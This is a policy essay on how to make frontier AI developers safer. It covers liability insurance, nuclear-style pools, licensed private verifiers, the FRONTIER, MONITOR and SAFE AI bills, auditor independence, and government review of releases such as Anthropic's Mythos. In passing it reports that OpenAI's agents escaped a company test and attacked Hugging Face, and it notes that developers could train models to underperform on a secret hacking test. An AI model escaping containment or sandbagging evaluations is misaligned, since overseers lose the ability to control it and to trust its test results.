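A developer can insure itself against claims like these. The insurer takes on the loss in return for a premium, which spreads the cost, but a company that no longer bears a loss has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Cristian Trout, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, asks when insurers do enough to prevent accidents to outweigh it. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if the answer is "often", though the company did not fund the research.)

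Compulsory insurance could make the developer with $3 billion test more or less. Suppose the law makes it buy $10 billion of cover. An insurer that can observe the testing charges $300 million after two weeks and $200 million after four. The extra two weeks cost the developer $50 million and save it $100 million, so it tests for four weeks, the right amount. If the insurer can't observe the testing, it may charge $500 million however long the developer tests. Testing then saves the developer nothing, so it does none, whereas without insurance it would have tested for two weeks. More people are hurt as a result, although the victims are paid in full.

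Good insurers have several ways to avoid the second outcome. They inspect customers' work, make them pay part of each loss, refuse to cover companies that ignore safety codes, and reject claims from customers who broke the policy's terms. Some pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Bad insurers win business by setting premiums too low, or teach their customers to comply only superficially and hide information.

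Trout expects insurance to help most where other pressures are weakest, as with catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Customers and courts already punish a company for small faults in its product, so an insurer can add little there. But a developer may neglect the risk of catastrophe because it would lack the money to pay the damages, because it expects a government rescue, or because its founders are too optimistic to prepare for something that has never happened. An insurer with its own money at stake has a reason to be more pessimistic about that risk.

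For frontier AI, Trout recommends that the law require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably with a single specialised insurer, ideally a *mutual* (an insurer that its customers own). A single insurer would not have to cut prices or inspections to keep customers, and each developer that co-owned a mutual would have a reason to stop the others from causing an expensive accident. Trout would forbid a developer to use a *pure captive*, an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would still in effect bear the risk itself.

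If a new developer needs insurance before it can train a model, and the only insurer is a mutual owned by its established rivals, they can price it out of the market in the name of safety. To prevent this, the government would have to supervise the mutual's prices and admissions, which requires some of the expertise that insurance was meant to supply.

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI losses. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims linked to AI. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. A few firms do sell insurance against AI losses. Munich Re, for instance, covers companies whose AI performs worse than promised. Insurers can estimate that kind of loss from a model's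 error rate, and one customer's loss doesn't necessarily happen at the same time as another's. They are more afraid of a flaw in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims in the same week.

### The nuclear insurance pool

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when insurers had no record of reactor accidents on which to base premiums. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, in the same bill that introduced public hearings after the Lake Erie dispute. Private insurers pooled their money to cover $60 million per accident, the government promised another $500 million, and the Act capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million.

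Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. The operator of a large plant now buys $500 million of cover from the insurers' pool. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. After a serious accident the operator also gives up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence or work out which supplier was to blame. Trout finds that insurance works best with rules like these, which direct claims to one party regardless of fault.

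The shared payment gives each operator a financial reason to care about other operators' safety. The insurers' pool inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. But federal regulators also inspect the plants, and the operators set up their own safety institute after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, so nobody can say how much of the industry's later safety record is due to insurance.

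The cap is the least attractive part of the system. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. After an accident that expensive in the United States, the operator would owe nothing for damage above the cap, and Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should compensate the remaining victims. The cap is therefore a subsidy, worth most to the plants whose accidents could do the most damage.

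Five AI developers would each need to put about $3.2 billion into a pool to match the nuclear total. Anthropic could easily pay that out of its share sale. But Amodei has warned that an attack by AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage came to $200 billion, the pool would cover 8% of it. A larger pool with no cap would give developers a stronger reason to be careful, though they would surely ask for a cap in return for joining.

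### A market for regulators

An insurer checks a developer's safety because it has money at risk. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, suggested paying private companies to do the regulating itself. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Under their proposal:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate.
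2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which has shown that its methods achieve that outcome.
3. Every company in the industry must hire one of them and obey its technical rules.
4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Private regulators could pay industry salaries and replace an outdated test without waiting for a legislature to act. They would compete on price, speed and convenience, but they could not lower the standard, because the government sets it.

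Hadfield and Clark (2023) add in *Regulatory Markets* that private regulators must believe they could lose their licences. The government therefore needs enough experts to judge whether the outcomes are good, though fewer than it would need to write every rule. It can judge outcomes fairly well for road deaths, which happen every day, but it cannot wait for a few AI catastrophes before comparing the regulators' records.

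How the government pays regulators matters too. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses evolutionary game theory to compare two schemes. If regulators earn a reward only when they catch a company behaving unsafely, companies learn to be careful around the vigilant ones. Those regulators then catch nobody, earn nothing and stop investing in better tests. It works better to pay regulators routinely and take the money away when they miss something they should have caught.

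### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in the U.S. House by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan in July 2026, would license *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that assess a developer's safety practices. The bill's main duties depend on the developer's size.

| | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
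| Large frontier developer | Those that also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it |
| Very large frontier developer | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending in the same period | Hire a licensed organisation to assess continuously whether the framework is good enough |

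The top tier would close a gap in Illinois's law, under which an auditor checks only whether a developer keeps its own promises. The tiers share a weakness with New York's revenue threshold, because a well-funded laboratory with no customers would have no auditor.

A verification organisation would report at least every six months, to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the organisation would then have seven days to give its opinion on the plan. If the organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

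A developer that broke these rules would face a fine of up to $1 million a day. That is stricter than the state laws, but a week-long violation would cost at most $7 million, far less than the $38 million that the hypothetical developer in the discussion of fines gained by skipping a week of tests. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

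The standard is loose. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk far enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A verification organisation proposes its own way to measure this, and the department decides whether to accept it. Two honest assessors could judge very differently a model that might cure diseases but also help someone start an epidemic. Clark and Hadfield wanted the government to specify the outcome so that regulators could not compete by being lenient, but this standard gives them room to do so.

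Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because it does not fix technical standards in law. Some in the industry think the bill goes too far, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

Trahan announced a revision on 19 November that would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hashim and colleagues compare Trahan's proposal with two newer bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use verification organisations but would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies, which avoids hiring private assessors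 but requires the government to find the staff.

### Who pays the assessor?

A developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a friendly one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a panel in December that his state was trying to solve this problem without expanding the government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The FRONTIER Act bars the yearly auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. For verification organisations, the bill mostly leaves the rules to the Commerce Department. These organisations would have to disclose their funding and check their staff for ties to the industry, and they could lose their licences if they stopped being independent. But the developer would still pick the organisation and could pick a different one next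 time. There are only a handful of very large developers, so losing one as a client might ruin an assessor.

Financial auditors have also had a conflict of interest, because they depend on the companies they audit for income. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, mainly consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress then banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created a public board to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay their own auditors.

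Credit rating agencies did more damage. The banks that sold mortgage-backed bonds paid for the ratings and could switch agencies if they disliked the grade. The official American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Bad models of the housing market explain part of this, so removing the conflict of interest would not have made every rating right.

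The best evidence for a remedy comes from an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

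Congress could do the same for AI. The FRONTIER Act already makes large developers pay fees to cover the cost of their registration, and the department could collect assessors' fees in the same way and assign the assessors itself. The bill also lets the department order a second assessment to check the first. But this would be less conclusive than checking a pollution report with a gas meter, because two teams testing the same model may honestly disagree. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the same panel as Fiefia that legislators should first decide what an AI audit would measure.

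Lawsuits would also do little to keep verification organisations honest. The FRONTIER Act would protect them from almost all claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is for deliberate misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and the victim would need unusually strong proof. Without some protection, perhaps no small organisation would assess a frontier model, but this much protection would leave a careless one with little to lose except its licence.

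Verification can also protect developers in court. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, describe an Ohio bill that would have courts presume a developer took reasonable care if a licensed organisation had verified it. A plaintiff could still try to prove otherwise. The bill would give developers a reason to volunteer for verification, and insurers could offer verified developers lower premiums. It would also make lenient assessors more valuable to developers, who would be buying legal protection as well as an opinion.

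Some developers will hire auditors before Congress decides any of this. On 3 December, the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord lets each company choose its own auditor.

### Rewarding safety

Governments can also pay companies to be safer. The economic case for doing so is strongest for safety research, because rivals can copy a developer's safety methods without sharing the cost.

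*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes a tax credit for safety research. The precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a credit for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of drugs for these diseases have won approval since. The companies already had money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel thinks AI developers need the same incentive, because OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the company's computing power and gave it only 1% to 2%.

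The cost of a tax credit for safety research depends on which spending it covers. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on safety research, and a 20% credit leads it to spend $1.2 billion. If the credit applies to the full $1.2 billion, taxpayers pay $240 million for $200 million of extra research. If it applies only to the increase, they pay $40 million.

The tax office would also have to distinguish safety research from ordinary product development. Arbel admits that this is difficult, since many safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. But he argues that developers already spend as much on capabilities as they want to, so they would have no reason to divert a modest subsidy to that work. A developer could still claim the credit without diverting anything, by relabeling work it was going to do anyway, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably. Arbel would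 use audits to prevent this, which again raises the question of who chooses the auditor.

Arbel also proposes a credit of perhaps 10% for customers who buy AI that has passed a safety certification. The credit would also apply to foreign models, and Arbel points out that Asian manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits. A discount that small would win back few customers who had left for DeepSeek's much lower prices, but it could matter when two models cost about the same.

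Governments could also favour certified developers when they buy AI. This costs less than a tax credit if the safer model is no more expensive, and it gives developers a reason to compete on safety for large contracts. But officials can use the same power for other purposes, as the US government did in its February dispute with Anthropic.

Arbel also suggests a presidential medal for safety research. He points to a voluntary American safety programme that rewards workplaces with little more than a flag and a listing on a government website. Participating workplaces have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages, though safe workplaces are more likely to join, so the programme probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

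Rewards are easier to pass into law than penalties, because no company lobbies against receiving money. But they have little effect when a developer can earn much more by forgoing them. A developer that expects to earn $500 million by launching six weeks early will not wait for a $40 million credit. The research a subsidy funds may matter more than the incentive it provides, because once a cheap and effective safeguard exists, a court can treat it as part of reasonable care, and a developer that leaves it out can lose a negligence case.

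## Does the state have better incentives than the companies?

Fines, audits and subsidies make AI safer only if the officials who control them want safer AI. In one respect, officials have better incentives than companies. The people an AI disaster would hurt can vote even if they aren't the developer's customers, and officials lose no revenue when a model launches late. But the United States government also buys AI, promotes the industry and wants the technology for its armed forces. In February 2026 it penalised Anthropic for limiting how the military could use its models, and in June it forced the company to withdraw two models that officials considered too dangerous to sell.

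### The government's other jobs

A government that buys AI wants a product that works and that intruders can't turn against it. It can demand both in its contracts, which may also benefit other customers. It has less reason to accept limits on its own use of the product, because those limits mostly protect other people, such as the targets of surveillance.

A government promoting its national industry gains from fast, visible growth. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hold the AI industry back, because he sees it as critical for global competition and as an engine for the stock market. An official who delays a model can expect complaints about lost business and Chinese progress within days, while letting a dangerous model through will probably not cause a disaster before the next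 election.

Chip exports show how far promotion can go. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies, were to get 225,000 of them. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

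House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. His department says it followed proper procedure in the smuggling case that prompted much of the criticism. Whatever the investigation finds, the department has a structural conflict because it promotes American business and also issued the order that took Anthropic's models off the market. The three main frontier AI bills in Congress would also place a new regulator there, recreating the Atomic Energy Commission's dual role of promoting and regulating an industry.

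A military power wants better AI than its rivals, and wants it first, so it has reason to hurry and to keep quiet about what its models can do. For the same reason, it will want to be strict about some dangers. Defence officials worry that an enemy could steal a model or use one to break into American networks, so they will probably take theft and hacking seriously and pay less attention to chatbots that feed teenagers' delusions. The federal measures of 2026 fit that pattern.

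### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic supplied Claude to the military under a contract worth up to $200 million, but did not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use. After they failed to agree in February, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the next day, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration has been defending the designation in court ever since.

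The Pentagon reasonably argued that voters choose a government to decide how the country defends itself, that nobody elected Anthropic, and that a commander doesn't want to discover mid-operation that a supplier objects to it. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic little, since $200 million is about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter. The designation put much more of its business at risk, because other military contractors might have to drop Claude as well. Other developers could see how expensive a safety limit can be when the government objects to it.

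Congress could set limits on military uses of AI so that companies don't have to. UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* describes a June proposal to set guardrails for weapons and surveillance systems that use AI. If the law imposed the same limits on every military use, no supplier would lose business by insisting on them. The argument for a safety floor is the same, except that this rule would bind the customer.

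### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began to consider how to review such models. The Next Web reported that a draft order would have required a 90-day review before release, and that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he feared the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

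The order he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, made the review voluntary and shorter. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out this process:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
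2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building falls into that category.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order directed officials to design this framework "with AI developers", but it left the threshold to the NSA director. Because the threshold concerns only hacking, a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen might fall outside the scheme. The order also disclaims any licensing requirement. It creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so if officials kept a developer waiting for 60 days, the developer could not rely on the order in court.

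Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration used a different power. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Mythos 5 and a second model, Fable 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

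Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after 19 days. If the official's account is right, this was a form of pacing, in which the government held back a capability until defences could catch up. Amodei asked for roughly this in September. The government did this without an agreement between companies, so no antitrust problem arose.

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked it to limit the release. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

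The review did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face that July. OpenAI's agents had escaped from one of the company's own tests, so a rule about which customers could use GPT-5.6 would not have stopped them. A review before release also does nothing about a model the developer has not yet offered to anyone, such as the more capable of the two in that test.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Two months later, Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress' critique, was still asking basic questions about it in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026): which models it covers, who may see it, and whether a developer in the scheme can still share models with foreign governments.

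### Why critics on both sides call it licensing

A *licensing* system requires official permission for an activity. No American law requires permission to release an AI model, but after June a developer could reasonably expect that if it ignored a request to wait, the government would find a way to make it wait.

Critics who agree on little else have objected to this. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, says the framework is "voluntary" in name only. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. It worries most about what a president could do in secret with such a power. Officials could name one political party's committee a "trusted partner" before an election and refuse the other party's, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested.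 No published rule prevents either of these hypothetical cases.

On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objects that nobody knows how to get a licence, because even officials do not seem to know what safeguards they would accept for a model as capable as Mythos.

Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, argues that truly dangerous models probably do need government oversight. But it objects that the June order followed a tip instead of a formal test, came after customers had started relying on the model, and used an export law for a purpose it was never designed for. Given the February dispute, outsiders also couldn't tell whether officials feared the model or wanted to hurt the company. The office of Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who has written a shutdown bill with a Republican colleague, is more forgiving. Its announcement of the bill said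 the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", which puts the blame on Congress for not providing a better one.

The administration's approach has some arguments in its favor. According to the order, the United States leads in AI because it has refused to burden the industry with regulation, and government should work with companies to get secure technology into use quickly. A voluntary scheme for a few powerful models, with compulsion as a fallback, interferes less with most developers than a licensing law would. Secrecy is also useful because a published test of hacking ability might teach attackers something, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. In June the government could act within days, while Congress has gone years without passing a general AI safety law.

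These are better reasons for keeping the test questions secret than for keeping the procedure secret. The government could publish who decides, how long they may take and what a developer must submit without revealing any software flaws.

### What discretion rewards

Officials have *discretion* when they can decide a case without following a fixed rule. It affects what a developer spends its money on.

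Suppose a three-month halt to sales would cost a developer $500 million and better safeguards would cost $60 million. For $20 million, the developer could win the goodwill of officials, for example by hiring their former colleagues and dropping contract terms they dislike. Under a published standard, a model with the safeguards is certain to pass and one without them is certain to fail. If officials decide at their discretion, the developer thinks the chance of a halt is 30% if it does nothing, 20% with safeguards, 15% with goodwill and 10% with both. The table shows the developer's spending plus its expected loss from a halt, in millions of dollars.

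| What the developer pays for | Expected cost under a published standard | Expected cost under discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 150 |
| Safeguards | **60** | 160 |
| Goodwill | 520 | **95** |
| Both | 80 | 130 |

The developer builds safeguards under the standard and courts officials under discretion, although a halt costs the same in both cases. Its choice depends on what it believes about the officials. If it believed that safeguards would cut the chance of a halt under discretion from 30% to 5%, their expected cost would fall to $85 million and it would build them. Officials with a record of judging models on safety alone can therefore get good results without publishing a rule. After the events of February and June, few developers can have thought the Trump administration had such a record.

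A published standard gives a developer no reason to do more than it requires, and it may miss a danger that nobody had thought of. Without one, a company that is unsure what officials will accept may be more cautious. OpenAI showed officials its plans before launching GPT-5.6, which a developer that only had to pass a fixed test might not have done. This caution is a real benefit, but it affected the timing of the release and access to the model, and nobody has shown that it made the model itself safer.

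The state's discretion over releases can also encourage a company to keep its best models for internal use. If a developer is unsure whether it will get permission to sell a new model, it may prefer to have the model do research inside the company while it waits. Customers and most outsiders cannot see what goes wrong there.

### Who would decide under the new bills?

In September, a coalition of groups ranging from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders asking that government, not AI companies, set binding standards (ARI, 2026). According to Stan (2026), a Senate draft that month would have imposed a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. The bills that followed would leave stronger state laws in place.

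In October, Senator Adam Schiff argued that voluntary promises could not work because there was "too much profit motive" and every company feared falling behind (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). On 3 December he introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does.

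The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Under it, government evaluators would test each model both before the developer used it internally and before release. The table compares these two proposals with current practice and the draft Anthropic showed to Congress.

| | Who decides | On what test | How a company can contest the decision |
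|---|---|---|---|
| Practice since June 2026 | The administration, acting through the Commerce Department | Unpublished | Export law rules out most court review |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluation by independent verification organisations | In court, unless Congress excludes it |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The commerce secretary | Safety standards set by the government | The sponsors promise "due process" |
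| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the department's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | The decision is already a court's |

Companies can normally ask a federal court to overturn an agency's final decision as arbitrary or unlawful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export decisions from most of that review, though a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. Simply moving the power to stop a model into an ordinary regulatory law would therefore give developers more protection than they had in June.

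The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises civil penalties, emergency authority and due process, but it doesn't describe an appeal. If a developer can keep selling a model while it challenges an order in court, the public bears the risk for months. If the model stays off the market until the case ends, a developer with a good case may win only after the model is obsolete. Anthropic's June framework includes an emergency order that takes effect immediately but lapses unless a court upholds it. This would limit both problems if the court's deadline were short.

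Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge to rule before the government could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the bill would arguably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. That is probably true, partly because almost nothing constrains the government now. A law that allowed the government to block fewer models could still give companies better incentives if it allowed the right ones to be blocked, but a test that only an imminent disaster could meet would rule out too many of those cases.

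Unusually, the SAFE draft covers the speed of AI development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could hold developers to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. With such a limit in force, companies would not need to agree among themselves to slow down, which could look like a cartel. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the draft's other provisions would take 18 months to apply. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so developers might release three generations of models before the standards applied.

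Government testing also needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a June proposal under which CAISI would test models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so understaffing would let models be released before testing was finished. If a missed deadline instead meant refusal, understaffing would block releases, and companies would have a reason to lobby for a larger testing budget. A legislature that fears an underfunded regulator might prefer this second rule for that reason.

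Another approach gives the power to a department with less interest in promoting exports. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains, it covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others, so it might not have applied to that attack.

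None of these bills is close to becoming law. From January, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They will need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. If Trump vetoes a bill, they will need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republicans in the House to override him. He might sign a bill that confirmed powers he already uses, but he would have less reason to accept one that required published tests and involved judges.

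### Would public control be safer?

Some people want the state to take over frontier AI development, or at least direct it much more closely. A state-run project would remove the commercial pressure to launch early. The developer in the first launch example skipped tests for fear of losing customers, a fear a public laboratory would not have. The state also answers, at least in principle, to everyone an accident might hurt, so it would count the full $40 billion of damage to outsiders. And if a single project replaced the American developers, they would stop racing one another.

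The other main argument for government control is better security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that no start-up could keep superintelligence safe from Chinese spies and that the government would have to take charge. RAND found that protecting a model from the best intelligence services would probably require government help, which supports part of his argument. A government can vet staff, guard buildings and use secret information about who is trying to get in. But it can provide that help without owning a developer, and the Army's ownership of Los Alamos did not keep Soviet spies out.

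The strongest objection to public control is that the race would continue between countries, under military control. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme whose stated purpose was to race to artificial general intelligence. Public control was therefore meant to speed up development. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang replied in 2025 that such a project would alarm China and might provoke it to sabotage American data centres.

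In the simplest version of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, with the range of capabilities set at 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 run a 50% risk of disaster. Two teams with an enmity of 1, meaning that each considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe, run the same risk. In this model, merging five companies into two national projects would not reduce the risk if it also raised enmity from 0.4 to 1.

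The absence of profit does not make people careful either. DuPont built the Hanford plutonium works for a fee of one dollar, and the US Department of Energy now expects the rest of the clean-up there to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission exploded about 100 nuclear bombs in the open air in Nevada, while assuring people who lived downwind that they were safe. Nearly 1,200 people later sued over cancers and other illnesses. A trial judge found for some of them in 1984, but an appeals court overturned the ruling three years later because the law protected the government from claims over policy decisions. Congress did not set up a compensation scheme until 1990.

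A private developer has more people watching it than a government laboratory does. After the Hugging Face attack, the victim spoke up, state attorneys general demanded documents, California sued and the European Commission sent questions. If a secret federal laboratory had lost control of the same agents, officials could have classified the evidence. California cannot easily sue the federal government, and the Commission has no power over it. Employees of a classified project also risk prison if they talk to a journalist. Competition also helps outsiders learn about failures at private developers, because each company has an incentive to point out its rivals' mistakes.

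Public ownership would also give whoever runs the government control of what might be the most powerful technology in the country. The Center for American Progress fears that secret approvals would allow favouritism, which would be easier still if officials ran the models themselves. Public ownership would also be expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, roughly a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. If the government bought only some of the shares, it would avoid most of that cost but would profit from faster sales, like any other investor.

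Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed something between regulation and ownership. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, under which a company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress to operate and would have to renew it every ten years. Its board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. The company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both, so Amazon and Google could no longer rent computers to developers while competing with them.

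The plan is a framework, not yet a bill, and it doesn't define an AI company. Directors under the plan would bring outside interests into a company without making the company's work secret. But a vote in Congress on each company's right to exist would give every developer a very strong reason to fund campaigns. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar prefer to ban superintelligence outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would cover a state project only if the government were willing to enforce it against its own military.

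Congress has never fully solved that problem for nuclear weapons. The 1974 law that split the Atomic Energy Commission gave the new safety regulator authority over civilian reactors but left the weapons plants to regulate themselves. In 1988 Congress added an independent board to oversee them. The board can inspect the plants and publish recommendations, but it cannot order the government to stop work.
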